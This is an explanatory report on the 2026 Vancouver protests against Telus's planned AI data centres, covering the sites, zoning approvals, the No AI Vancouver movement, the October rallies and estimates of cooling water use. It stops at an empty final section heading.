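# Vancouver's October 2026 protests against AI data centres, with Capilano University students

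## What did Telus plan to build in Vancouver?

In early October 2026, people in Vancouver protested against AI data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that train or run artificial intelligence. They said Canada's push to catch up in AI put profit above Indigenous resources, critical minerals, fossil fuels and rivers.

The backlash in British Columbia started with an announcement on 11 May 2026, according to Phan Nay (2026) in *Vancouver's Growing Anti-AI Movement*, a report for the online magazine The Tyee. Telus, a telephone and internet company based in Vancouver, said that it would build two AI data centres in the city and expand a third in Kamloops, a smaller city in the province's interior. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, made the announcement alongside Telus's chief executive, and Vancouver's mayor, Ken Sim, spoke in support. Telus said that customers had already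 taken all the capacity of its first AI data centre, which opened in Rimouski, Quebec, in September 2025.

### What an AI data centre does

A data centre is a building where rows of computers store, process and pass on data. An AI data centre differs mainly in its chips. According to Vancity Lookout, a local news outlet, an ordinary processor has between two and a couple of dozen cores, the parts of a chip that do the calculating, and switches from task to task. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has hundreds or thousands of smaller cores that all work at once. Training an AI model means adjusting a vast set of internal numbers until the model's outputs improve. Both training a model and running it for users involve simple arithmetic that splits easily into parallel pieces, so GPUs do most AI computing.

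They also use a great deal of electricity, almost all of which turns into heat. Without cooling, the metal parts can warp, Mohammad Shahrad, a computer engineer at the University of British Columbia, told Vancity Lookout. Data centres have traditionally used large air-conditioning systems that evaporate water and release the heat outdoors. Telus instead proposed a closed loop, in which cold water runs through pipes behind the servers, picks up heat, releases it elsewhere and recirculates. A site for an AI data centre therefore needs a very large power connection and somewhere to send the heat.

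The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is about what a thousand household microwaves draw running at once. Multiplying power by hours gives energy, so a 100 MW data centre running at full power for a day uses 2,400 megawatt-hours.

"Hyperscale" has no agreed definition, according to Vancity Lookout, which offers at least 5,000 servers and more than 10,000 square feet as a rough guide and counts both Vancouver sites as hyperscale. So does *Vancouver Is Getting AI Data Centres. That's Not Good* (Enoch, Longhurst and Pettigrew, 2026), an opinion piece by three researchers at the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank. In the Vancouver dispute, the word is also used for sites that draw more than about 50 MW, and only the larger of the two meets that definition.

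Telus calls each of these buildings a "sovereign AI factory", though its announcement also uses "data centre". The company and the federal government use "sovereign AI" to mean AI computing located in Canada and under Canadian control. "Factory" is meant to distinguish training and running models from plain storage, although Enoch and colleagues suspect that the new name was also a way to avoid the opposition that data centres attract. Vancouver's planners use a third term, "bulk data storage", which their by-law defines as storing information on operating servers in an enclosed building. This definition does not distinguish a hall of GPUs from a backup archive. Councillors were given this term when they voted on the downtown site in 2023.

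### The three sites

TELUS (2026) announced a cluster of more than 60,000 GPUs, starting with 85 MW that it had secured from BC Hydro, the publicly owned provincial power utility, and growing to more than 150 MW by 2032. Both power figures are totals for all three sites, including Kamloops. The Government of Canada (2026) announcement, released the same day, included no GPU count or power figures, so these numbers come only from Telus, which attached the standard warning to investors that actual results may vary materially.

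*Steel, concrete, and code*, an article about the launch in the Canadian technology outlet BetaKit, gives a breakdown by site. The opening dates below come from Telus.

| Site | What was there in May 2026 | Opening | GPUs | Power at full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamloops | A Telus data centre of 215,000 sq. ft. | Later in 2026 | Up to 12,500 | Up to 25 MW |
| 111 East 5th Avenue, Mount Pleasant | A 1977 office building, long the headquarters of the software company Hootsuite | End of 2026, growing through 2028 | 13,000 | 26 MW |
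| 150 West Georgia Street, downtown | A steam plant under reconstruction | 2029 | More than 50,000 | Up to 100 MW |

The power column adds up to 151 MW, which fits Telus's total. The GPU column adds up to more than 75,000, which is consistent with "more than 60,000" but oddly far above it. Telus's release gives the 60,000 figure for the whole cluster, while Vancity Lookout gives it for the two Vancouver sites, which add up to about 63,000. Megawatts are probably the better guide to size.

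The City of Vancouver's *CD-1 Rezoning* (2026) lists the expected load in the application for 111 East 5th Avenue as up to 40 MW, rather than 26 MW. Cooling and other equipment besides the chips might account for the difference, but city planning staff did not break the figure down.

Westbank, a local property company that had worked with Telus on the Telus Garden complex downtown, is the developer of both Vancouver buildings. At 111 East 5th Avenue, which Westbank calls M3, it planned to keep the existing shell, fill the office floors and two levels of underground parking with servers, and put a café or restaurant at street level. The waste heat would go into a city-owned network that warms nearby buildings. Before the pandemic, Westbank had meant to add three floors of offices on top, according to Daily Hive's *Telus to build massive AI data centres at two Westbank properties* (2026).

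The downtown site, next to BC Place stadium, holds a 1960s steam plant that heats more than 200 downtown buildings through 14 kilometres of underground pipe. The plant's owner is Creative Energy, a private utility that Phan Nay describes as partly owned by Westbank. In 2020 council approved a 17-storey office tower over a rebuilt plant, but demand for offices then fell. By January 2026 Westbank was considering a 48-storey hotel and apartment tower with a data centre in its base, according to Daily Hive's *Westbank's major downtown Vancouver office tower project at steam plant site* (2026). Soon afterwards Allied Properties, a real estate trust that had lent money on the site, told investors that the plan was now a ten-storey building devoted to AI. The location was attractive because BC Hydro was already installing a new underground transmission line to feed Creative Energy's planned electric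 boilers, and the steam network could take the data centre's heat.

Westbank was also short of money. In July 2024 it told Creative Energy that it could no longer complete the structure for the new steam plant. In an April 2025 ruling, the provincial utilities regulator recorded a debt to secured lenders of about $171 million plus interest. According to Daily Hive's *10-storey, artificial intelligence-focused data centre pivot*, Allied and Westbank wanted to sell a major portion of the site to a Canadian operator and use the proceeds to repay part of Allied's loan. Allied was counting on about $125 million in December 2026. These financial pressures help explain why an office project became an AI project so quickly.

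Telus promised 98 per cent renewable power, recycled water from BC Place, and enough recovered heat for the equivalent of 150,000 homes. It said its closed-loop cooling would use 80 per cent less energy and 90 per cent less water than cooling in a traditional data centre.

### Who decides what

Three levels of government backed the plan, and each controls something different.

The federal programme for large sovereign AI data centres took proposals from 15 January to 15 February 2026. Solomon said that it received 160. Telus's was the first he announced publicly. The Government of Canada called the project "proposed", said it was using non-binding memoranda of understanding with promising bidders, and stated that it had not yet committed or distributed any funding. The subheading of the article by Enoch and colleagues described the federal government as "subsidizing" the Telus projects, but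 on the government's own account no subsidy existed at that point, though it clearly meant to look for ways to help. Federal backing also did not include electricity or a building permit.

The province and BC Hydro control the power supply. Since 1 February 2026, new data centres in British Columbia have had to compete for a capped supply, according to the law firm BLG's *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026). The cap for the first two years is 300 MW for AI projects and 100 MW for other data centres, under the Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework*. When it launched the competition, the Government of British Columbia (2026) expected to notify the winners in September 2026. Telus already had its 85 MW in May, so it presumably got that power outside the competition. The remaining 65 MW or so was still a goal. BC Hydro had committed 39 MW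 to the downtown building by early 2026, and Allied said there was a clear path to 50 MW and the potential to reach 100 MW.

The city zones each lot for a list of permitted uses, and staff can approve a project that fits the list without a council vote. The Director of Planning approved a different data centre this way in February 2026, a three-storey building on industrial land, according to the City of Vancouver's *3448 Cornett Rd*. If the use is not on the list, the owner needs a rezoning, which means City Council changes what owners may build on the site, usually after a public hearing. The owner then needs a development permit, which settles the design, and then a building permit.

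In May 2026 the two Telus sites stood at very different points in this process.

**111 East 5th Avenue** still needed all of it. Westbank told Daily Hive that the building already hosted a data centre and that there was "no change in use". But according to the City of Vancouver report, the existing industrial zoning does not allow data centres. Westbank had filed its plans in September 2025, and council had not voted on them when Telus announced that the building would open by the end of 2026. Hootsuite was still the main tenant in January.

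The staff report, finished at the end of June, recommended approval with conditions. Before the rezoning could take effect, Westbank would have to produce a study showing a workable way to deliver the waste heat to the city's network, and pay for the equipment. If the city's head of engineering was not satisfied, the data centre could not go ahead. Staff also thought Westbank had asked for too little floor space, because parking levels count towards a building's permitted floor area once they hold servers instead of cars. Correcting that could require a further zoning amendment. In July, council sent the application to a public hearing and then returned it to staff, Fishman (2026) reported in *AI data centers are coming to Vancouver*, an article for the University of Victoria's student newspaper.

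**150 West Georgia Street** was much further along. Telus documents given to BetaKit said the site had the necessary municipal approval, which was correct for the land use. In 2023 Creative Energy applied to add bulk data storage to the uses allowed in the planned office tower. The city mailed about 3,600 postcards and received six comments, five in favour and one mixed, according to the City of Vancouver's *CD-1 (818) Text Amendment* (2023). Nobody wrote in before the hearing on 28 September 2023 or came to speak, and the councillors present for the vote approved the change unanimously, according to the City of Vancouver's *Public Hearing Minutes* (2023). The change took effect on 27 February 2024.

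Westbank later told BetaKit that both projects had been through "extensive public consultation" during their rezoning, which overstates what happened at the downtown site. The city notified neighbours about servers in a 17-storey office building, not a 100 MW building used only for servers. The rezoning also secured very little in return. Enoch and colleagues found only one binding public benefit, a payment of $295,425 for childcare or affordable housing. They missed a public art contribution of about $34,000, but they are right that the jobs and renewable power Telus promised in 2026 were not conditions of the 2023 approval.

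Even with permission to use the land for data storage, a project needs approval for its form and a development permit under the site's zoning by-law, the City of Vancouver's *CD-1 (818)* (2022). Council approved the form of the office tower in 2023, but Westbank later replaced that design with a ten-storey one. It is unclear whether the new building had any permits of its own in May 2026, but underground work had been going on since 2023 under permits for the parking levels and the shell of the new steam plant.

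## What happened in early October 2026, and how did the protests get there?

By the start of October 2026, two weeks before the city election, the downtown site had land-use approval and the Mount Pleasant application was back with city staff. No AI Vancouver, the group behind the earlier protests against the Telus plan, asked its supporters to protest again on Saturday 3 October.

### Saturday 3 October

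The group posted its programme on Instagram two days beforehand. *No AI Vancouver march tomorrow and more before(see below)*, a notice on the website of the local activist group Ecosocialists Vancouver, reproduces the text. People planned to make signs at Jonathan Rogers Park from 10 am and hear candidates for city office speak at noon. They would set off at 1 pm and reach the Vancouver Art Gallery, downtown, at 3 pm. The organisers also promised a "low sensory tent" for anyone who needed a break from the crowd. The park is in Mount Pleasant, within walking distance of one of the disputed sites, an office building that Westbank wants to fill with servers.

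The programme shows only what the organisers planned, and the evidence that the rally took place comes from one of its speakers. In *Take the toys from the boys and save our planet instead*, an opinion piece for the news site Sitka Media, Cruz (2026) recalls speaking on the gallery steps in early October as a BC Greens candidate for the provincial legislature. That fits the programme, which had the march ending at the gallery. Cruz was writing six weeks later, as a committed opponent of data centres, and gets at least one date wrong, placing the group's first rally in March, two months before Telus announced anything. Even so, Cruz is unlikely to be mistaken about having given the speech.

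It is unclear which city candidates spoke at the park or how many people came. The police, the organisers and news outlets do not seem to have published a count. A crowd in the thousands would have been far larger than any of the group's earlier ones, since the organisers' highest estimate for their biggest march, in June, was 1,200. An election campaign might have drawn thousands, but no named source confirms that number. There is no sign of a second Vancouver protest that week. The speeches in the park, the march and the gathering at the gallery were parts of one event.

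It is even harder to establish what students from Capilano University, a public university in North Vancouver, did that day. Some may well have marched, but No AI Vancouver called the protest, and press reports of the group's May and June marches do not mention Capilano. Vancity Lookout's *In cities across Canada hundreds gather to oppose unchecked AI data centre* (2026) describes the group's founder, Torin LaRocque, as an 18-year-old university student but does not name his university. Fishman, who profiled him for a student newspaper in Victoria, calls him a Vancouver resident. This evidence does not support calling LaRocque a Capilano student or saying that Capilano students led the march.

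### What the protesters said

Between May and November, organisers and marchers voiced most parts of the charge that Canada's push to catch up in AI puts profit above Indigenous resources, critical minerals, fossil fuels and rivers. None of them is on record making the whole charge at once.

Opponents of the data centres repeatedly objected to companies profiting at the community's expense. In September Solomon Yi-Kieran, a council candidate who had spoken for the cause all summer, complained that "tech bros and CEOs rake in the profits" while local communities bear the costs (Jäger, 2026, *COPE calls for moratorium on AI data centres*). Sarah Foot, a Mount Pleasant resident, said in a statement that the neighbourhood's resources "should be used to contribute to the community, not extract profit from it". Emily Lowan, leader of the BC Greens, told Fishman that British Columbians were now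 expected to cheer for "tech billionaires squeezing profit out of us" at the expense of clean water.

At the June march, Chuck Wright, who lives two blocks from the Mount Pleasant site, told Phan Nay he was worried that the province was considering more liquefied natural gas and more hydroelectric dams as demand for power soared. Cruz blames AI for "directly creating the need for more oil and gas".

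The Indigenous part of the charge was much less explicit in Vancouver than in speeches at the Prairie rallies. Phan Nay reported that in June a marcher named Kiana carried a sign protesting at how much "has been taken from this land" and asking whether the water had to go too. She may have meant the dispossession of First Nations, logging and mining, or all of these. None of the Vancouver marchers and organisers whom reporters quoted that summer mentioned critical minerals. They talked most about water.

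The one-line charge also omits the organisers' repeated complaint that nobody had asked the public. Guerric Haché, a 36-year-old organiser with No AI Vancouver, told Vancity Lookout that the protesters felt the projects had "been imposed on them". In July, Daily Hive's *Huge protest rally against Vancouver AI data centres happening this weekend* (2026) quoted him as saying that decisions about AI came from "far-away corporate boardrooms and caucus meetings", and that objections to data centres were rooted in frustration with "the prioritization of the needs of the powerful over the needs of the people". In his view, the two buildings had given people a local and tangible symbol of democratic decline.

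Some of this frustration came from how the city described the projects. Haché said the early material for the Mount Pleasant site was "very short and kind of vague", and gave no real indication that the site would use much more electricity or need cooling. One resident, who works in the technology industry, learned of the proposal from a city sign and thought the two-week comment period was too short for people to understand the project. She asked Vancity Lookout not to print her name because she feared that employers might penalise workers who criticise AI in public.

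The city replied that it had followed its standard process, with public notice, published documents and a chance to comment before any council decision. It said it had used the term "bulk data storage" because that is the established zoning category. It added that electricity demand, cooling, noise, backup power and water use are not usually detailed during rezoning, and that staff review them later, when considering the development permit.

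This answer shows that the city followed its rules, but it also supports much of the complaint, because the public hearing comes at the rezoning stage and residents mainly asked about things the city normally settles afterwards. The staff report in the Mount Pleasant case did include the expected electrical load, but it was not ready until the end of June, more than a month after the first march.

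### How the marches began

LaRocque had been following the spread of data centres in the United States before he heard about the plans for Vancouver. "If no one else was going to do it, someone had to," he told Fishman. He had never attended a protest. He and a friend, Mary Easton, put up posters and posted on Instagram. The march took place on 23 May, twelve days after the Telus announcement. Lowan later said she believed it had come together with a week's notice.

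Daily Hive's *Massive protest march against Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic* (2026) described the plan the day before the march. People would make posters at Victory Square, meet at Waterfront Station, and walk down Granville Street and over the bridge to Granville Island. The police were working with the organiser and planned to have officers there. LaRocque described himself as an initiator of the group rather than its leader, and said he was inspired by "the devastation these centres are causing to people living nearby". His main concern was the environment. He roughly estimated how much water the chips would need, and asked why Vancouver should give up water while its residents were already under restrictions.

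The march was a success for a first attempt. CP24's *Hundreds march in opposition to AI data centres in Vancouver* (2026) reported a large crowd on Granville Street, with signs about water use, corporate interests and "AI slop", a common term for low-quality machine-made text and images. One marcher, Ashley, said that data centres were "sucking up all the resources", referring to American towns. CP24 noted that the Vancouver buildings would be smaller than many in the United States. According to The North Star's *Proposed Telus AI infrastructure* (2026), the marchers went on to City Hall instead of stopping at Granville Island as planned. The North Star and Lowan both noted how many of the marchers were young, and Lowan called the turnout "amazing".

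City councillor Sean Orr was more careful than most of the crowd around him. He told CP24 he had been getting a lot of emails about the data centres and was trying not to have a "kneejerk reaction". He knew the Vancouver sites were different from the big American ones. He was concerned about the use of scarce land in a dense city, and about whether the federal government could deliver the control over data it was promising.

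In Daily Hive's *Huge protest against Vancouver AI data centres sparks response from Telus*, a Telus representative responded to the march by calling the investment "a critical national asset" and saying that the buildings would be the most sustainable of their kind in the world. The parts of the reply that Daily Hive quoted addressed the environment and national control of data, but not the complaint about consultation.

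### From a march to a movement

The second march, on Saturday 27 June, started at the Art Gallery and crossed the Cambie Bridge to City Hall. Daily Hive's *Protest march to stop Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic* (2026) listed the planned speakers as Lowan, Yi-Kieran, the mayoral candidate Stephanie Allen, and Eddy Pedreira, a digital artist and union representative. By then, the call to join had spread well beyond the group's own Instagram account. What's On Queer BC's *Say ‘No’ to AI Data Centres in Vancouver* urged readers to attend, listing water first among its reasons.

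On 8 July more than 100 people met at the Russian Hall in East Vancouver to discuss the data centres. Some came because they lived near the sites, and others because they feared for their jobs or their schools. Alex Carson of No AI Vancouver told them that people across the political spectrum saw AI as "a threat to our very humanity", Phan Nay reported.

The organisers planned the third protest as a rally rather than a march, for Sunday 26 July at the Art Gallery. Haché told Daily Hive that they wanted to spend the time on speakers, next steps and getting supporters to meet one another as the group turned towards the election. He added that the rally would not hold up traffic. It appears to have gone ahead, because Cruz counts at least four rallies between the spring and early October, and the two marches, the July rally and the October protest make four.

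The reporters' estimates in the table come from Phan Nay, and the organisers' estimates come from Haché. The petition is the one No AI Vancouver shared, and Daily Hive published the running totals shortly before each protest.

| Protest | Reporters' estimate | Organisers' estimate | Petition signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May, march from Waterfront Station | About 500 | 500 to 700 | More than 1,400 on 22 May |
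| 27 June, march from the Art Gallery to City Hall | Nearly 1,000 | 1,000 to 1,200 | Nearly 14,000 on 22 June |
| 26 July, rally at the Art Gallery | No count; Daily Hive expected hundreds | No count | More than 17,000 on 23 July |

The organisers' attendance ranges begin roughly where the reporters' figures end, so the two agree more closely than protest counts often do. Attendance roughly doubled between May and June. The petition grew tenfold over the same month, then by only about a fifth in the next. The petition is a weaker measure than the marches because people who live far from Vancouver can sign it online. LaRocque told Fishman that the group's own team had grown to between 300 and 400 people by late August.

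The June march was also the first to be part of a national protest. Haché said that groups had coordinated demonstrations on the same day in 13 other cities, across British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan, Ontario and New Brunswick. In Olds, a small town in Alberta, Kayla Piccinin was opposing a complex of ten data centres and ten gas power plants that would begin about 130 metres from her front door. "I'm not necessarily anti-AI," she told Vancity Lookout. Near Regina, residents were fighting a 300 MW data centre proposed by Bell, one of Telus's main competitors. The group there, No Data Centres on Treaty Land, was already holding its fourth protest, so the movement did not simply spread from Vancouver.

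All these places faced a rapid building boom. The Council of Canadians, an advocacy organisation, counted five hyperscale data centres in operation in Canada and at least 96 in development. Anne Pasek, who researches data centres and climate politics at Trent University in Ontario, saw in the June protests a "country-wide democratic gap" in which communities lacked the information and time to assess developers' proposals. Pasek is outside the campaign, but her diagnosis is close to Haché's. It also explains why people with different complaints could agree to demand a delay.

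### What the group wanted, and who joined it

No AI Vancouver's demand changed over the summer. In May it shared a petition to stop the Vancouver data centres outright, and LaRocque spoke of helping to halt their construction. By late June he was calling for a halt until people better understood the long-term local, environmental, electrical and financial effects. In July Haché asked for a pause on hyperscale data centres until rules ensured "impact management, democratic participation, and community benefit".

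The later version is easier for a politician to accept because it would still allow data centres that meet the rules. But the group does not seem to have addressed a problem with the word "hyperscale". If it means more than about 50 MW, as it does in the Council of Canadians' toolkit, a pause would cover the downtown building but not the smaller one in Mount Pleasant, which still needed a rezoning vote. The group plainly wanted to stop both, so the pause would need to set a lower threshold or define hyperscale by floor area and number of servers, as some people do.

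The movement's supporters also disagreed about how far to go. "I hate AI," Kiana told Phan Nay at the June march. "There's nothing good about it." Rules on noise and water will not satisfy someone who thinks that, but they might well satisfy Orr or Cheryl Cameron, who lives two blocks from the Mount Pleasant site and was worried about heat and the noise of industrial fans. Many people in her area have no air conditioning and rely on open windows in summer. Supporters could all march for a pause without settling their disagreement.

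Artists and animation workers had their own grievance. In a release before the June march, No AI Vancouver said that AI companies had built their products on the "blatant theft" of copyrighted works, and that this hurt artists, writers and filmmakers across Canada. This was also a local concern because Vancouver has a large film and animation industry. Pedreira, the president of the Canadian Animation Guild, had fought for protections against AI in his own workplace. He told the July meeting that AI was not inevitable and that "the united power of workers" would stop it, and the crowd cheered. Daily Hive also listed guild leaders among the speakers for the 26 July rally, along with parents from Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces.

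These workers' grievances, though, are only loosely linked to the two buildings. A model that Telus's customers train in Quebec can imitate an illustrator's style just as well as one trained on West Georgia Street, and blocking a data centre in Vancouver would not compensate anyone for past copying. Haché's remark about a local symbol probably best explains why they joined. Most of what artists object to happens in places where they cannot march, and a building downtown gives them somewhere to protest.

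The political allies came mainly from the left. The Coalition of Progressive Electors (COPE), a left-wing city party, attended the marches, ran town halls on data centres and started its own petition, which had more than 8,000 signatures by 10 July. Orr, Allen and Yi-Kieran all belong to COPE, and posters for Allen hung around the Russian Hall on the evening Carson and Pedreira spoke there. The BC Greens were the other regular presence, and both parties called for a moratorium. No AI Vancouver also asked every candidate in the city election where they stood on AI. Haché told Daily Hive that the July rally was meant to show "a concrete electoral risk" to politicians who would not commit to a pause.

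Haché said that the group's supporters held "a remarkable diversity of political and social views". That may be true of the crowd, but the politicians whom reporters named at the group's events belonged to COPE or the Greens, so a councillor from another party could reasonably have seen the marches as partly an opposition campaign. The group set aside the hour before the October march for speeches by municipal candidates.

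### The same weekend in Regina and Edmonton

The Vancouver march was one of several on 3 October. No AI Vancouver called the date the "International Day of Protest Against AI". Chiong (2026), in *Community rallies against the AI data centre*, an article for the University of Regina's student newspaper, calls it the National Day of Protest against AI data centres and mentions demonstrations in Canadian and US cities. Chiong's name for the day limits the target to data centres rather than AI as a whole.

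In Regina, people gathered in front of City Hall and marched around downtown. Residents had first organised against the hyperscale data centre outside the city when it was only a proposal, but by the time of the march it was being built. According to Chiong, the marchers opposed the construction and continued to demand transparency about the project.

More than 100 people gathered outside the Alberta legislature in Edmonton on 3 or 4 October, according to Appel (2026), *Anti-datacentre rally in Edmonton emphasizes Indigenous rights*, a report for Alberta Native News that other outlets reprinted. The text gives 4 October, as does an earlier printing under the same title in Calgary Journal (2026), but a photo caption in the later printing gives 3 October. Both printings carry the same reporter's story, so they are not independent evidence for 4 October. 3 October seems a little more likely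 because the other protests took place that day.

The Indigenous case against the data centres was clearest at the Edmonton rally. Taz Bouchier, an Elder, opened it by acknowledging the Indigenous land the crowd was standing on. She asked when people had lost sight of the value of water, and answered, "When money came into play. That's all these data centers are about." Appel also quotes Sheldon Sunshine, chief of Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, which is challenging a water licence for a huge data centre planned in northern Alberta. Sunshine mostly asked questions about what happens to land, water, wildlife and air when such projects run for decades, and who was assessing the combined effect of several projects in one region. He said he understood the economic case, which is that data centres would give Alberta a new market for its natural gas, and that asking these questions "does not make us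 anti-development".

Heather McPherson, a federal MP for the left-wing New Democratic Party, said the government's priority was "to make billionaires wealthy at the expense of every single one of us". She contrasted the speed of data centre approvals with the lack of new homes and clean water facilities, and objected to the use of AI to cut public service jobs and fight wars. But she insisted that opponents of data centres were not against technology, a different position from the one No AI Vancouver's name implies.

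It is unclear whether a single organisation coordinated the day. Local groups had arranged a shared date among themselves in June, and they may have done the same in October, with American groups joining in. The protests differed between cities. Vancouver's programme focused on candidates for city office, Regina's marchers were trying to stop a building already under construction, and Edmonton's crowd gathered at the legislature to oppose provincial and federal policy.

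## How much water would the data centres use?

Vancouver's marchers talked about water more than anything else. Before the June march, What's On Queer BC said the data centres would need "millions of liters of water daily". Telus, by contrast, promised to use 90 per cent less than a traditional data centre. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, because 90 per cent less than millions of litres can still be hundreds of thousands. The amount depends mostly on how the buildings are cooled.

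### How cooling uses up water

According to *Data Centre Futures*, a guide by the engineering firm Arup, a data centre's cooling system removes heat in two stages. It carries the heat from the computers out of the hall, then to cooling units outdoors. Both stages typically use closed loops of air or liquid. Most data centres cool the computers with air, but about 22 per cent use liquid, which works better for densely packed chips.

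Data centres that consume a lot of water usually lose most of it in outdoor cooling towers. Warm water trickles through moving air, and some of it evaporates, which cools the rest. The operator has to replace what evaporates and also drain the system regularly, because minerals build up in the remaining water. Operators prefer drinking water because contaminants in surface water clog the equipment, according to National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication.

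The main alternative is a dry cooler, in which fans blow outdoor air over sealed pipes of liquid, as in a car radiator. It uses almost no water, but it can't cool the liquid below the temperature of the air outside. On a hot afternoon the operator may have to run industrial refrigeration as well, which takes much more electricity. Operators can therefore often save water by using more power, and some governments require them to. Halton Region in Ontario bans the use of municipal water for cooling, so a 17 MW data centre proposed there would use air, according to *Proposed Data Centre in Burlington*, a page on local politician Marianne Meed Ward's website.

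Telus planned to use direct-to-chip cooling, in which liquid runs through plates attached to the chips. Chips run hot, so fairly warm liquid can still cool them, and outdoor air can cool warm liquid on all but the hottest days. Telus could therefore plausibly cut both water use and cooling energy, especially in Vancouver's mild climate. But a "closed loop" data centre can still lose water to evaporation, because a building can have sealed pipes running past its chips and an evaporative cooling tower on its roof. In Water Canada's *Hamilton Council rejects landmark data centre pause*, Nann, a city councillor in Hamilton, Ontario, similarly warns municipal leaders to look at the complete loop and not just the daily intake.

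Engineers compare data centres by water usage effectiveness, which is the litres of water a site uses in a year divided by the kilowatt-hours its computing equipment uses. A lower number is better. People often quote an average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, which seems to fit a data centre that relies on cooling towers all year. Evaporating a litre of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a site that sheds all its heat this way evaporates about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, and the water it drains off brings the total to around 1.8. The average is therefore too high for a data centre that needs cooling towers only in hot weather.

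### The organiser's estimate

The day before the first march, LaRocque, No AI Vancouver's founder, told Daily Hive that the data centres would use more than 1,400 litres of water a day if each of 60,000 GPUs handled one prompt (a single request to an AI model) daily. That is about 23 millilitres per prompt. *Got Questions About AI Data Centres in Vancouver?* (Phan Nay, 2026) cites a 2023 study that put 10 to 50 ChatGPT queries at up to 500 millilitres, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. LaRocque's estimate falls within that range.

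LaRocque's figure of 23 millilitres now looks much too high. A UBC Wiki page for an engineering course puts a typical AI reply at 0.42 watt-hours. Even at 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, that reply would use about 0.76 millilitres, roughly a thirtieth of his figure. This correction alone would reduce his total to about 45 litres a day.

LaRocque's other assumption, one prompt per GPU per day, is too low by a far larger factor. According to the same course page, ChatGPT handles around 2.5 billion prompts a day. At his rate, it would need 2.5 billion GPUs. Telus's figures work out at about 2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the building's other power use. That is 48 kilowatt-hours a day, enough for more than 110,000 typical replies. A real GPU would also do longer jobs, including training, and would sometimes sit idle, but a busy GPU produces about the same heat whatever it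 is working on.

With both corrections, 60,000 GPUs would use about 5.2 million litres a day at the benchmark rate, or about 520,000 litres after Telus's promised cut. The lower figure is about 370 times LaRocque's estimate of 1,400 litres, which is roughly what four people in the region use in a day, counting business as well as home use. His estimate therefore made his own case look much weaker than it was. Telus's reply to him, which Daily Hive published after the march, also weakened the company's case, because the 300 million litres a year it said it would save implies remaining use about 65 times LaRocque's estimate.

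### An estimate from power

Estimating water use from electricity use avoids guessing about prompts. At 85 MW, the power Telus had secured for its first phase, the data centres would use 2.04 million kilowatt-hours a day. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, that is about 3.7 million litres of water a day, and a 90 per cent cut would reduce it to about 0.37 million. The table gives the same calculation for the full plan and for the two Vancouver sites without Kamloops, which is far outside the region and does not share its reservoirs.

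| Sites and power | Litres a day at 1.8 per kWh | Litres a day after a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|
| All three sites, first phase, 85 MW | 3.7 million | 0.37 million |
| All three sites, full size, 150 MW | 6.5 million | 0.65 million |
| Vancouver sites only, full size, 126 MW | 5.4 million | 0.54 million |

These estimates assume full power around the clock and count all the electricity as computing, which makes them somewhat high. But the power figures may be low. The Globe and Mail report *Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres* (Galea and Castaldo, 2026) gives up to 163 MW for the two Vancouver sites, which would raise the last row by nearly a third.

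Metro Vancouver, the regional body that supplies drinking water to more than three million people, says the region uses an average of one billion litres a day, rising to 1.5 billion in summer. At full size and with no water savings, the two Vancouver sites would add about 0.5 per cent to the average, as much as about 16,000 residents use. With the promised cut, they would add about 0.05 per cent, as much as about 1,600 residents use.

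"Millions of liters" fairly describes what conventional cooling towers would need at this scale, but not what Telus proposed. Daily Hive's coverage of the opposition quoted a figure of one to five million gallons a day from the environmental law group Earthjustice, which is a poor guide to Vancouver. If those are US gallons, the range is about 4 to 19 million litres a day. At the benchmark rate, data centres with evaporative cooling would use that much at a capacity of roughly 90 to 440 MW, and the top of that range is far beyond anything planned in the city.

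None of this includes the water used to generate the data centres' electricity. Most of British Columbia's electricity comes from hydroelectric dams, and their effects on rivers are a separate question.

### Ninety per cent less than what?

Telus's two water figures, a 90 per cent saving and 300 million litres saved a year, are consistent only if its "traditional data centre" uses surprisingly little water. They imply about 333 million litres a year for traditional data centres and about 33 million for Telus's, as Phan Nay worked out. That is about 91,000 litres a day for Telus's. At 150 MW, the traditional centres would use only 0.25 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 0.3 if the saving covers just the Vancouver sites. If they used 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a 90 per cent cut would save roughly two billion litres a year.

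Telus may have chosen a realistic local comparison, since even a traditional data centre in a cool city might evaporate water only on warm days. It may also have assumed that the buildings would run well below full power. Telus does not appear to have published its method, so the promise could mean anything from about 91,000 litres a day to the 540,000 or so in the table's last row. Telus's announcement said consumption "will be 90% lower", while iNFOnews, a British Columbia news site, reported a reduction of "up to 90 per cent", which would allow a smaller one.

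A proposed data centre in Nanaimo, on Vancouver Island, offers a rough comparison. The Discourse's *What's the deal with the proposed data centre in Nanaimo?* reports that it could use up to 25 million litres of water a year. The Martlet, a student newspaper, gives the city's estimate as up to 69,000 litres a day, which is about the same, and notes that the building is not intended for AI. Telus promised that its whole plan would use only about a third more water than this one conventional building. Better cooling might achieve that, but the promise is ambitious.

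Telus also planned to draw some of the water from other sources, including recycled water from BC Place, but The Logic, a business news outlet, reported that the company would mainly use recycled water. BetaKit reported that Telus was also exploring the use of rainfall. Recycled water would spare the drinking supply. Rain is less useful unless the operator stores a lot of it, because cooling needs the most water in summer, when Vancouver is dry.

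Summer poses another problem for the design because Telus wanted to send waste heat to nearby buildings, which need little heating in July. The city's heat network is also too small. Phan Nay reports that it supplied 63,000 megawatt-hours of heat in 2025, while a 26 MW data centre in Mount Pleasant would give off about 228,000 in a year. Even if the network took all its heat from the data centre, most of the waste heat would have to go somewhere else.

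The City of Vancouver's report on the site requires a design that offers heat to the network before sending it to "other heat rejection systems", and notes additional mechanical equipment on the roof. If that equipment cools without evaporating water, the building could use very little. If it does evaporate water, What's On Queer BC is right that a "closed-loop" data centre can use the most water in hot, dry weather. Telus told Phan Nay that its coolant absorbs heat without letting water evaporate, which is true of a sealed loop around the chips. But a sealed loop needs only occasional topping up, so the remaining 91,000 litres a day suggest that the design included some evaporation or another regular use of water.

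### The 2026 water restrictions

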